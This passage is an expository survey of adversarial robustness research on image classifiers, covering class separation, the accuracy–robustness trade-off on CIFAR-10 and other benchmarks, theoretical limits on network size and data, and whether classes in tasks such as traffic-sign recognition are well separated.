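The method builds a network of the training examples, linking any two from different classes that are within 2r of each other. It then deletes as few examples as possible to leave no links. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds the smallest set to delete. With three or more, that problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly, but a greedy method deletes at most twice the minimum number of examples. Any kind of classifier can then be trained on the remaining examples.

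The pruning experiments used nine two-class datasets and classifiers based on nearest neighbours and decision trees. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, pruning increased the average distance to the closest adversarial example by a factor of 1.19 to 4.69. Adversarial training made the same classifier easier to fool on eight of the nine datasets. Each picture in the image datasets was compressed to only 25 numbers, so the results are weak evidence about full-size images.

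Pruning gives up some accuracy on the deleted examples to gain robustness on the rest. The same work defines the r-Optimal classifier as the one with the highest robust accuracy at radius r. If r is 0, this is the most accurate classifier. Otherwise, the regions where it robustly predicts different classes must be at least 2r apart, so it gives up the examples between them. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) establishes when classifiers trained on pruned data approach this optimum as the data grow. If the classes are already r-separated, pruning deletes nothing, and the distance-based classifier in the theorem is r-Optimal, with 100% robust accuracy.

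### Why trained networks fall short

No network trained in the usual way comes close to that. To find out why, Yang and colleagues trained networks with several methods and measured how smooth each one was and how well it generalized to new images. To estimate smoothness, they searched within the perturbation radius of each test image for the largest ratio of change in the network's output to change in the image. The average of these ratios is an empirical version of the local Lipschitz constant. The generalization gap is the difference between a network's accuracy on training images and on test images, and the robust generalization gap is the same difference in robust accuracy.

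On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 0.031 and a ten-step attack, they found:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Lipschitz constant | Generalization gap | Robust generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (no defence) | 93.81% | 0.00% | 426 | 6.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 80.74% | 21.32% | 29 | 14.16 | 3.94 |
| Locally linear regularization | 91.44% | 22.05% | 95 | 8.56 | 4.50 |
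| Robust self-training (λ=2) | 83.87% | 41.75% | 24 | 15.86 | 43.54 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26 | 16.33 | 49.94 |
| TRADES (β=6) | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13 | 14.47 | 42.65 |

Gradient regularization penalises steep changes in the loss, and locally linear regularization penalises curvature in it. Robust self-training adds the loss on ordinary images to the loss on attacked ones. (Its inventors also used unlabelled images, but Yang and colleagues left those out to make the comparison fair.)

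The adversarially trained network correctly classifies 99.84% of its training images, and 93.45% when they are attacked, so robustness barely reduces clean accuracy on those images. The loss appears on new images, where clean accuracy falls to 83.51% and robust accuracy to 43.51%. If robustness and accuracy conflicted for these pictures, the conflict should have appeared in training too.

The trade-off nearly vanishes on easier data. On MNIST, the larger of two networks reached 99.59% clean accuracy and 98.73% robust accuracy with TRADES, compared with 99.51% clean accuracy with natural training. On Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 93.47% to 90.33% and raised robust accuracy from 7.89% to 82.25%, though only for a perturbation radius of 0.005. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a fraction of a point mean little.

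The evidence on smoothness is weaker. The most robust methods do produce much smoother networks than natural training, as the theorem would suggest. But gradient regularization and a milder version of TRADES (β=1) both have Lipschitz constants of about 28 on CIFAR-10, while their robust accuracies are 21.32% and 43.66%. The constant can't determine robustness by itself, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any of its answers. Robustness depends on how far the correct score leads the others relative to the constant, and a network can be smooth simply because its scores hardly differ.

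### What dropout added

Yang and colleagues attributed the robust methods' loss of accuracy to poor generalization from training images to new ones, so they tried dropout, a standard remedy. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any of them. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES (β=6) from 91.83% to 93.46% and its robust accuracy from 58.12% to 63.24%. An improvement in both is hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off between them.

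The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10. TRADES improved in robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32%, and its clean accuracy was almost unchanged. Adversarial training and robust self-training gained between one and two points of clean accuracy but lost some robust accuracy, and their networks became less smooth.

The generalization gaps narrowed in every robust method, but a gap can narrow partly because training accuracy falls. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, the robust gap shrank by 16 points, from 42.65 to 26.49. Robust accuracy on test images rose by less than 4 points, and the rest of the change came from lower robust accuracy on training images.

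### Networks that had seen the test images

Yang and colleagues also tested whether standard networks could represent the classifier they had proved exists. They trained the networks by robust self-training, with access to the test images. The networks reached 99.98% robust accuracy on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy of 99.99% or better on all three.

Training on the test set is normally cheating, but here it shows three things about these images: their correct labels don't conflict at the usual radius, the networks are large enough to classify them all robustly, and existing training methods can find suitable weights. This counts against one explanation of the trade-off, which Morris and colleagues attribute to Nakkiran, that robust networks lose accuracy because the classifiers available in training are too simple.

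It can't show that a network could learn the same answers from the training images alone, because a network that has seen the test set can memorise it. In the random-label control, CIFAR-10 is still separated at this radius, so by the same theorem a perfectly robust classifier exists for the random labels too. But training on some of the images would not help a network predict the random labels of the rest.

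### What the reviewers objected to

Three reviewers assessed the paper by Yang and colleagues for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One objected that the classifier in the proof compares each input with every training example, so all the training data would have to be available whenever the system ran. The reviewer thought this infeasible or against policy. In a hospital, it could mean installing other patients' scans along with the software. Yang and colleagues answered that they meant the classifier only to prove that separated data do not force a trade-off, not to be used in practice. The reviewer raised the paper's score, but also doubted that classes are well separated outside curated datasets.

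Another reviewer said that a ten-step attack could not measure true robustness. This was a serious complaint because many defences have looked strong only because the attack was weak. The rebuttal cited appendix results from a stronger attack, which targets each wrong label in turn for 20 steps. It reduced the robust accuracy of TRADES (β=6) on CIFAR-10 from 48.58% to 46.05%, and that of adversarial training from 43.51% to 42.11%. The drop was larger on SVHN, from 58.12% to 52.82% for TRADES. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same, and the reviewer accepted that the attack was strong enough.

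That reviewer still considered the paper borderline, because it showed that robust methods generalise badly but did not explain why. The reviewer also wanted a comparison with early stopping, which ends training before the network starts to overfit and which earlier work had found more useful than other remedies. The third reviewer wrote that dropout "is not a solution" and that the paper offered no method that was both robust and accurate. Yang and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that such a method should exist. The area chair, who weighed the reviews, judged that they had made "novel and solid contributions" and hoped the criticism of their smoothness measure would lead others to find better ones.

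The third reviewer's complaint seems accurate but a little unfair as a criticism, because a proof that something is possible can redirect research without achieving the thing itself. But such a proof doesn't provide better networks for an engineer who needs a pedestrian detector next year.

### The answer to the proven trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on a task they invented, any very accurate classifier must have poor robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues accept the proof but deny that the task resembles image classification. The task's classes are not r-separated for any r, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features follow normal distributions, which are unbounded and so overlap between classes. The proof also requires an attacker who can shift every weak feature by the full distance between the two classes' averages. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the usual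 attacker can move an image about 15% of the distance between the closest two images of different classes.

This reply holds only if photographs of different classes are separated in general, and Yang and colleagues measured only a sample. They acknowledge this limit, but expect images of different classes to come close so rarely that a test set will not contain such a pair. They also cite two groups who estimated the lowest robust error any classifier could have on standard datasets and found it to be zero at typical perturbation radii.

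The invented task shows why a separated sample is not enough. Suppose someone draws 50,000 examples from it, with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. Two examples almost always differ greatly in at least one of the noisy features, so even the closest pair from different classes would typically be about 4.4 apart. Half that distance is 2.2, far more than the 0.06 the attacker needs. The sample would therefore pass the separation test far more easily than CIFAR-10 does. A classifier that memorised the sample could be perfectly robust on it, but would still face the theorem's full trade-off on fresh examples.

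So the measured distances don't refute an inherent trade-off on their own. A better reason to doubt one is that people can still recognise a cat after a change of 8/255.

Tsipras and colleagues had also acknowledged that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier might exist for some benchmarks, the possibility that Yang and colleagues defend. Even then, they wrote, the best current models may get their accuracy from features that an attacker can reverse. Robust training stops the network from relying on those features, so accuracy falls unless the network can learn more robust ones from the data it has.

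## The case that robust classifiers exist but are hard to learn

Several theorists accept the proof that separated classes allow a perfectly accurate and robust classifier, but doubt that it helps much in building one. The classifier in the proof needs every image that could belong to each class, whereas a real system has a network of limited size, a limited number of examples and a training method that may produce a different classifier. Any one of these limits can prevent robustness, at least on data that theorists have designed to show this.

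### The size of the network

A network of reasonable size can fit a training set robustly. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved that for N training examples from two r-separated classes, each with d input values, a network with about N·d weights can classify every example correctly under all perturbations smaller than r/2. Measuring how far an input is from one training example takes roughly d weights, so about N·d are enough to check all N examples. For CIFAR-10, N·d is about 154 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. *The Cost of Robustness* shows that when the perturbation radius is small compared with the separation, robust fitting takes no more weights than ordinary fitting, for which the number grows only with √N.

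New images are much harder to classify robustly. Li and colleagues first showed that separation alone is a very weak assumption, because for some separated classes a network needs a number of weights exponential in d even to classify unaltered inputs. Ordinary networks classify photographs well, so photographs must have some further structure. Li and colleagues therefore added about the simplest structure there is, a flat boundary with one class on each side. A linear classifier can then be perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs, and a fast algorithm can learn a nearly perfect one from a number of examples proportional to d. But achieving low robust error can still require a network whose size is exponential in d.

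The proof uses a grid. Suppose each input has three values. The first two place it at one of 16 positions on a four-by-four grid, and a coin toss decides the class at each position. The third value is slightly above 0.5 for one class and slightly below 0.5 for the other, so a linear classifier that uses only this value is always right. The classes are also well separated, because inputs of different classes occupy different grid positions, which are at least 0.25 apart.

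An attacker can set the third value to exactly 0.5 with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to determine the class from the grid position alone. The labels came from coin tosses, so it can do this only by storing them. With d input values and K positions along each side of the grid, there are K^(d−1) labels to store.

A network's VC dimension is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. For networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero when their input is negative, the VC dimension grows no faster than a power of the number of weights. Li and colleagues deduce that some labellings of the grid need at least about K^((d−1)/6) weights, even if the network may get a small constant share of the inputs wrong. In their construction, a gap as wide as CIFAR-10's allows K = 4 positions along each side. With d = 3,072 input values, the bound is about 10³⁰⁸ weights.

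However, photographs do not fill the space of possible images. Li and colleagues cite work that described MNIST digits with about ten numbers instead of 784. They prove that if the data lie on a smooth surface with k dimensions, the necessary size is exponential in k, up to a logarithmic factor, rather than in d. They also prove that some classes on such a surface need a size exponential in k.

This version has limited bearing on real attacks because it counts only perturbations that keep the image on the surface, and an adversarial perturbation can easily leave it. The lower bound is also proportional to (2r√(d/k))^(−k/2), which is large only if the classes are close together. For MNIST, with a gap of 0.737 and k = 10, the expression in brackets is about 6.5, so the bound is far less than one weight and rules nothing out.

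Li and colleagues conjecture that robust accuracy falls on new images because practical networks cannot express the right classifier, not because training methods are poor. Experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that network size is not yet the main problem. When Yang and colleagues trained networks on the test images, the networks robustly classified nearly all of them. Prach and Lampert trained a network that was provably robust on almost every training image at an ℓ2 radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255, but it did much worse on new images. They expect larger networks to help only once there is far more data to fit.

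### The number of examples

The idea that robustness takes more data than accuracy goes back to *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues. They studied two Gaussian clusters with centres that mirror each other, and chose the noise so that a single example is enough for good ordinary accuracy.

Suppose each input has 3,072 values. Every value of a class centre is +1 or −1, and each input adds random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner with one labelled example can use it as the weights of a linear classifier. This classifies about 98% of new inputs correctly, because the noise in the example is independent of the noise in a new input, so their combined effect mostly cancels across the 3,072 values. But the weights are mostly noise, and an attacker who knows them can shift every value in the direction that favours the wrong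 class. Shifts of at most 0.5 per value reduce accuracy to about 1%. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, the noise in each weight falls from 5 to 1, and accuracy under the same attack rises to about 99.9%.

In this model, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with √d, while one example is still enough for accuracy. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proved that one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones give a classifier that is both accurate and robust. The unlabelled examples are enough to locate the clouds, so the label is needed only to tell which class each cloud belongs to.

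Schmidt and colleagues' clouds overlap, so their result doesn't directly address Yang and colleagues' argument. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, studied classes that a linear classifier can separate perfectly even under perturbations of radius r. If r is the largest radius for which this is possible, only one boundary works, and a learner needs enough examples near the edges of the classes to locate it. For some data of this kind, the expected robust error after n examples is at least proportional to d/n, where d is the dimension, while ordinary error falls in proportion to 1/n regardless of dimension.

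A little extra separation between the classes removes the dependence on dimension, because many boundaries are then robust. If the classes have a margin γ beyond r, and the data have diameter D, the robust error is at most proportional to (D/γ)²/n. Bhattacharjee and colleagues achieve this bound with an adversarial version of the perceptron. It finds the worst perturbation of each example and, if the classifier gets that wrong, uses the perturbed example to correct the weights.

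This is consistent with the result from Li and colleagues, whose classes were also far apart and linearly separable, because the linear classifier on their grid depends on the tiny third value and so is not robust. Learning is easy for Bhattacharjee and colleagues because a simple rule stays well away from both classes, which the distance between the classes doesn't guarantee. CIFAR-10's classes are more than far enough apart at the usual radius, but no linear classifier comes close to separating them, so the encouraging result does not directly apply.

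### No Free Robustness

Prach and Lampert used a construction much like the grid to prove a limit on what any learner can do with a given amount of data. For n training examples, they set the number of input values to d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7. For a training set the size of CIFAR-10's, n is 50,000 and log₂ n is about 15.6, which rounds up to 16, so d is 23.

Each of the first 22 values is randomly +1 or −1, so there are 2²², or 4,194,304, possible combinations. A coin toss decides the class of each combination in advance. The 23rd value is a tiny number whose sign matches the class.

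A perfectly robust classifier exists for this task. It rounds the first 22 values to +1 or −1, which undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and looks up the class of that combination in a table. A perfectly accurate classifier is also trivial to learn, since it only has to use the sign of the 23rd value. But an attacker can set the 23rd value to zero, which leaves the learner dependent on the table. The 50,000 examples reveal at most 1.2% of the table, and for the remaining 98.8% the learner can only guess. Its average robust accuracy is therefore at most

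0.012 + 0.988 × 0.5 = 50.6%.

The theorem puts this below 51%, on average over the coin tosses, for every learning algorithm, with any size of network and any amount of computation. A learner that memorized every example would need about 16 million of them to reach 99%, and each additional input value would double that number. Unlike in the task that Tsipras and colleagues invented, where the robust feature was sometimes wrong, the robust features here always determine the class, but the learner cannot find out how they do so.

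### What more data does for CIFAR-10

To test whether data also limits robustness on real images, Prach and Lampert trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on subsets of CIFAR-10. They counted only test images with a certificate of at least 36/255 in ℓ2 distance, so a weak attack could not inflate the results. They made proportionally more passes over the smaller subsets to keep total computation equal. Each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about five percentage points. Extra computation without extra data helped much less.

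With all 50,000 images, certified robust accuracy was about 62%. If the trend continued, reaching 95% would take between six and seven more doublings, or about five million images. The trend probably flattens before then, as it does on MNIST. The best comparable network that Prach and Lampert cite reached 78.1% after its developers added a million images from a generative model, compared with about 84% if the trend had held, though generated images may be worse training material than photographs.

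Prach and Lampert also measured how quickly the distance to the nearest training image shrinks as the training set grows. The rate suggests that CIFAR-10 images have an intrinsic dimension of about 28. Even so, bringing a typical nearest neighbour within an ℓ2 distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images. This is far fewer than the roughly 10³⁰⁷³ in their general theorem, but still unattainable, so any practical robust classifier will have to do more than compare images with stored examples.

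They then looked for an equivalent of the tiny 23rd value in CIFAR-10. Principal component analysis rewrites each image as a mixture of 3,072 fixed patterns, ordered by how much of the variation between images each pattern accounts for. The late patterns vary so little that a small perturbation can overwrite them. Prach and Lampert trained ordinary and robust networks on images rebuilt from only some of the patterns:

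| Patterns kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | Robust network, certified test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

An ordinary network trained on patterns that carry only 2% of the variance reaches 85% accuracy, while a robust network trained on the same patterns does no better than guessing. The first 16 patterns are large enough to survive a perturbation, and an ordinary network can use them to fit at least 99% of the training images, but they are much less useful for classifying new images. Prach and Lampert conclude that CIFAR-10 shares some characteristics with their construction.

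Both kinds of network do nearly as well on the first 512 patterns alone as on complete images, which suggests that the resemblance is limited. An ordinary network can use the fragile patterns but gains little from them. The patterns between the 17th and the 512th must contain much information that is both robust and learnable from 50,000 images, while the 23-value task contains none.

### What training settles on

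Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training set, and gradient descent tends to reach some rather than others. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias and usually credit it with helping networks do well on new data, but it can also lead training away from a robust solution.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) considered inputs that form k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres are at nearly right angles to one another, and each is √d from the origin. If d is 10,000 and k is 400, the centres are about 141 apart. A robust two-layer network can give each cluster its own unit, which responds only to inputs near that cluster. An attacker who starts from a cluster's centre then has to move the input by more than 50 to change the answer.

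Ordinary training produces something closer to a linear classifier that adds up all 400 centres, with a plus sign for one class and a minus for the other. An attacker can push an input slightly against each of the 400 terms, and the effects add up, just as small pixel changes did for the cat-or-dog classifier. A total move of √(d/k), here 5, is enough to change the linear classifier's answer. Frei and colleagues proved that the trained network is vulnerable at a distance of the same order, even though it classifies nearly all unaltered inputs correctly.

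This happens however wide the network is. A single perturbation, with its sign reversed for one class, works on nearly every input and on every network that such training could reach. That fits how adversarial changes carried over between Szegedy and colleagues' networks. By contrast, the nearest-neighbour classifier is robust on these data when the clusters are tight.

The reason is that training favours small weights. Frei and colleagues analyse gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown that it approaches a solution with the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, or at least a point that satisfies the conditions for one. In a linear classifier, the smallest weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the data, but in a two-layer network they need not. For example, if 200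 of the clusters belong to one class, a single unit that responds to all of them has about a fourteenth of the total squared weight of 200 separate units.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved an earlier version of this result for individual training points instead of clusters. It covered robustness only on the training points, and its basic form required fewer training points than each input has dimensions. In their experiments, the same perturbation still changed almost every answer when the dataset was much larger than this limit.

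If training tends to produce fragile networks, changing the units might make it produce robust ones. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, multiplied each unit's usual response by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. A unit that points at the average of six clusters has a cosine of 0.41 with each of them. Squaring the cosine cuts that unit's response to each cluster to 17% of the usual value, but does not reduce the response of a unit that points straight at one cluster to that cluster. Training then tends to give each cluster its own unit.

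Min and Vidal proved that a classifier with one unit per cluster withstands much larger perturbations than one that averages the clusters. They conjectured that training produces the first kind of classifier with their modified units and the second kind with standard units, and tests on artificial data with ten clusters supported this. In networks trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, the modified units improved robustness and slightly improved accuracy. Contrary to what the theory would suggest, individual units did not come to represent single digits.

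Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the conjecture for standard units in a slightly simpler network, whose second layer stays fixed. They also proposed a different remedy, labeling the clusters and not just the two classes, and proved that training on these finer labels gives a network that withstands perturbations of order √d. To test this on photographs, they divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. A network trained on all ten labels, with its outputs then combined into the two groups, was more robust than one trained on the two groups directly.

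Finer labels can't be the whole remedy, because standard CIFAR-10 networks already train on ten labels and have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255. Each label may still cover several kinds of picture, such as different breeds of cat, but nobody has a complete list of these to train on. The proof also assumes that d, the number of input values, is at least of order k¹⁰, or roughly ten billion for ten clusters. The averaging still appeared in a simulation with ten clusters and only 3,072 input values, so the assumption probably comes more from the method of proof than from the averaging itself.

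All four studies analyse training on unaltered examples. They help explain why ordinary networks are fragile, but adversarial training can find robust weights. Yang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network can withstand attacks on most of its training images and still fail on many new ones. A shortage of data explains that failure better than implicit bias does.

### Coin tosses and photographs

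On the grid and in the 23-value task, coin tosses decide the labels, so a learner can't infer the class of one position from the class of another. Photographs are more regular, since a cat that moves a little to the left is still a cat. Li and colleagues note of their own first result that separation alone would allow even ordinary classification to be exponentially hard, yet networks manage it in practice. Whatever regularity makes that possible may also help with robust classification, although their theorem on linearly separable classes shows that it doesn't have to.

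Prach and Lampert cite human vision as proof that an accurate and robust classifier exists for photographs. They assert this without measuring it, and people are accurate partly by definition, because they supply the labels that count as correct. Still, if people do recognise objects in photographs robustly, the task does not require an exponentially large network, because a human brain has perhaps 10¹⁵ connections, far fewer than the 10³⁰⁸ weights that the grid would require.

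Human vision is weaker evidence against the argument about data. A ten-year-old who takes in ten glimpses a second for 16 hours a day has seen about two billion images, some 42,000 times as many as there are in CIFAR-10's training set. Very few came with a label, but the learner in Schmidt and colleagues' model also relied mostly on unlabelled examples. The comparison is rough, because successive glimpses are nearly identical and evolution had already shaped the visual system. Still, it makes it plausible that 50,000 small pictures are too few to learn a robust classifier from, even though the classes are well separated.

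## Are the classes in safety-critical tasks well separated?

One reviewer of the paper by Yang and colleagues wrote, "There exist no real world data where the classes are well-separated." The reviewer argued that real photographs suffer from uneven lighting and imperfect lenses, and that other objects usually hide part of the subject. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Yang and colleagues said that this objection confuses variation within a class with separation between classes. Images of one class can vary by any amount, so long as none comes within 2r of an image of another class. On their account, poor lighting makes pictures of turtles more varied but doesn't turn any of them into pictures of fish.

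Dim lighting can shrink the gap between classes. Dimming two photographs to 30% of their brightness multiplies every difference between them by 0.3. The closest two CIFAR-10 images from different classes are 0.212 apart, so at a little under 30% brightness, an attacker with the usual radius of 8/255 could turn both into the same image.

Yang and colleagues claimed little about tasks outside the benchmarks. They warned that focusing on curated datasets "may lead to a false sense of security", because real tasks such as steering a car are far more complicated. In their reply, they suggested adversarial pruning for data whose classes overlap, though this reduces accuracy somewhat.

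### What a sample can show

The smallest distance in a sample is at least as large as the smallest distance in the population it came from, because adding images may create a closer pair but can't remove an existing one.

None of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images lies within 0.219 of a training image from another class. If the test images are a fair sample, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of new images are that close to one. This covers only distances to the 50,000 training images, so a new cat picture could still be very close to a truck picture that nobody has taken.

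The number of input values also matters. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, give an upper limit on half the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two of n inputs, each with d values between 0 and 1:

half the smallest distance ≤ n^(−1/d).

For a million inputs of five values each, the limit is 0.063, so some pair must be fairly close. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the limit is 0.996, which rules nothing out because half the distance between two images can never exceed 0.5. The images are so sparse in the space of possible images that a wide gap between them is weak evidence about their classes, as the control with random labels also suggested.

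*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) proposes testing a classifier against random corruption within a radius of half the smallest distance between examples of different classes. This radius depends on the dataset, not on what people can see. A single mislabelled duplicate would reduce it to zero.

### Distance in pixels and likeness

Two images can be close in pixel distance without looking alike. Park and colleagues point out that r-separation considers only the distance to the nearest image of another class, so an image can meet the condition and still be closer to another class than to its own. This is usually true of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ∞ distance, which is why the nearest-neighbour classifier does so badly on them.

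Simple image processing also changes the distances between classes. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) measured how far each class was from the others, averaging over the closest 10% of its images. It used ℓ2 distance because it found ℓ∞ distances between images unrepresentative. Turning every MNIST pixel fully black or white moved the classes much further apart, while blurring the digits moved them slightly closer. Raising the saturation of CIFAR-10 images steadily increased the distance. Robust accuracy mostly rose and fell with the distance between classes, which fits the pattern in *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness. But distance doesn't fully explain robustness, because the original MNIST digits were slightly more robust than one blurred version whose classes were further apart.

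Resolution has a similar effect. If software shrinks two photographs by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels, the ℓ∞ distance between them can't grow and usually falls, while the ℓ2 distance falls by at least half. Two scenes may therefore be separated in the camera's original images but not in the smaller copies the network receives.

### The best accuracy any classifier could reach

R-separation depends only on the closest pair of images from different classes, so it is more useful to know how many images even the best possible classifier would get wrong under attack. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows how to compute this number for two classes. Like adversarial pruning, the method links conflicting examples, but it counts the unavoidable errors instead of deleting examples.

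A set of five cat images and five dog images has 25 cat–dog pairs. If the two images in a pair are at most 2ε apart, an attacker can reach a common image from both, so every classifier must fail on at least one of them. If only one pair is this close, a classifier can fail on just one of its images and get the other nine right, so the best possible robust accuracy is 90%.

A second link lowers this limit only if it joins a different cat to a different dog, in which case the limit falls to 80%. If it joins the same cat to another dog, accepting an error on that cat resolves both conflicts, and the limit stays at 90%. The largest set of links in which no two share an image is called a maximum matching. When the classes have equally many images, the lowest possible error is the number of links in this set divided by the total number of images.

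Bhagoji and colleagues express the same result as a transport problem. Pair every cat with a dog, at a cost of 0 if the two are linked and 1 if they are not. In the first example the cheapest complete pairing has an average cost of 4/5, and their theorem gives

4/5 = 1 − 2 × lowest error,

so the lowest error is 0.1. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, also used matching, and derived limits that hold even for a classifier with no ordinary errors.

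Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes. Under ℓ∞ distance, the classes were too far apart for the limits to be informative. Under ℓ2 distance, the classes were furthest apart on CIFAR-10, where an attacker needed a much larger change to reduce the best classifier to guessing than on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Yet CIFAR-10 was the hardest to train on. Adversarial training stopped working there at a radius of about 1.5, compared with 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST.

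With more than two classes, the limit on a classifier's accuracy under attack can depend on more than which pairs of images can be confused. Suppose an attacker can confuse a cat with a dog, the dog with a horse, and the horse with the cat, but can't turn all three into the same image. A classifier that picks at random between the two possible labels gets each animal right half the time. If all three can become the same image, the best it can do is a third. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) therefore records conflicts among larger groups as well as pairs. The larger groups made little practical difference. At an ℓ2 radius of 3, CIFAR-10 has about 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million conflicting groups of four, and including them did not change the computed limit.

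Dai and colleagues found that the lowest possible error on CIFAR-10 is zero at ℓ2 radii of 1.0 and 2.0. The best certified models they cite had errors of 60% and 80% at those radii, though certified error also counts images for which the model may be robust but the proof fails. They also trained a network with TRADES on 3,000 pictures of planes, birds and ships, and its error never fell much below 60% at a radius where the lowest possible error was close to zero.

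These results confirm that current training achieves far less robustness than the collected images allow. They are weaker evidence about the task itself, because the method gives a limit of zero whenever no two images conflict, regardless of what their labels mean.

### Images that nobody has collected

To draw conclusions beyond the sample, researchers have to make assumptions about images outside it. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, computed the lowest possible error for two CIFAR-10 classes (cats and dogs in the usual numbering) from the images alone. It stayed at zero up to an ℓ∞ radius of 40/255, five times the usual radius. They then replaced each image with many copies with Gaussian noise. This raised the lowest possible error at an ℓ2 radius of 3 from zero to 25%.

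That 25% estimate is unrealistic for photographs. The clouds' width was half the average distance between a cat and a dog. Since the error without noise was zero at radius 3, nearly all cats and dogs must be more than 6 apart, so the width must be more than 3. Noise that strong exceeds the full range from black to white at every pixel. The calculation mainly shows how much the answer depends on assumptions about what lies between the images.

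Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, dispute the claim that classes are well separated. They argue that taking a photograph loses information, so the same image may show a cat or the back of a dog. If one image can have two correct labels, the gap between those classes is zero. They also note that when people relabelled CIFAR-10, more than a third of the images ended up without a single certain label.

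Zhang and Sun estimated how densely each class fills the space of images by placing a small cloud around every known image and adding the clouds together. They then spread each class outwards by the attacker's radius and measured the overlap between classes. They concluded that no classifier can have a certified robust accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. They see support for this limit in the results of certified training, which rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% by 2023.

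The 67.49% figure is hard to accept as a real ceiling. The width of the clouds largely determines how much the classes overlap, and a few thousand images per class give little information about the right width in 3,072 dimensions. The best networks now also classify about 75% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under strong attacks at 8/255, four times the radius used for that figure. Attacks can miss errors, but they would have to miss a great many here for the ceiling to be real. The uncertain labels are better evidence that some classes touch, though they account for only a small part of the estimate. Zhang and Sun put the lowest possible error without an attacker at about 3–5% for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

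### Signs and signals that people designed to differ

Published pixel distances between classes of traffic sign are hard to find, and Yang and colleagues did not measure any. Traffic signs may be better separated than cats and dogs, because road authorities choose signs that drivers can tell apart at a glance. A stop sign, for example, has its own shape as well as its own colour and wording. But speed-limit signs differ from one another only in their digits. The most similar of the four collections that Yang and colleagues measured is SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and it had the narrowest margin of the four.

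*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) counts the attributes that differ between classes in a German collection of signs, where each sign has a recorded colour, shape, symbol and text. Some classes differ in only one attribute, so a model that identifies signs by their attributes can mistake one valid sign for another by misreading a single attribute.

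The researchers created a margin by keeping only some of the signs and dividing them into two classes, one merging eight speed limits from 20 to 120 and the other containing the priority-road sign. The classes differ in at least three attributes, so a model can misread one attribute and still be closer to the right class. But a car needs to identify which speed limit applies, and the merged class doesn't distinguish between them.

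The separation between signs also depends on their distance. The digits 6 and 8 differ by one short stroke, which close up changes some pixels from white to black, a difference of nearly 1. As the sign recedes, the stroke covers less of any one pixel. Once it covers under about 6%, the difference is below 16/255, and an attacker with a radius of 8/255 can make a 60 sign and an 80 sign into the same image. In fog that halves the contrast, the threshold is about 12%. A car can usually wait until it is closer, so a robustness requirement for signs would make more sense if it stated a distance and visibility.

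Railway signals can be well separated in ℓ∞ distance but not in ℓ2 distance. Suppose a distant lamp fills one pixel, which is pure red for "stop" and pure green for "go". The ℓ∞ distance between the two images is 1, so an attacker would need a radius of 0.5, about 16 times the usual 8/255. The ℓ2 distance is 1.41, so a radius of 0.71 is enough, which is smaller than both ℓ2 radii at which Dai and colleagues compared certified models. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues do not report a measured separation for any railway task, and neither side of the dispute over accuracy has offered one.

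### Classes cut from a continuum

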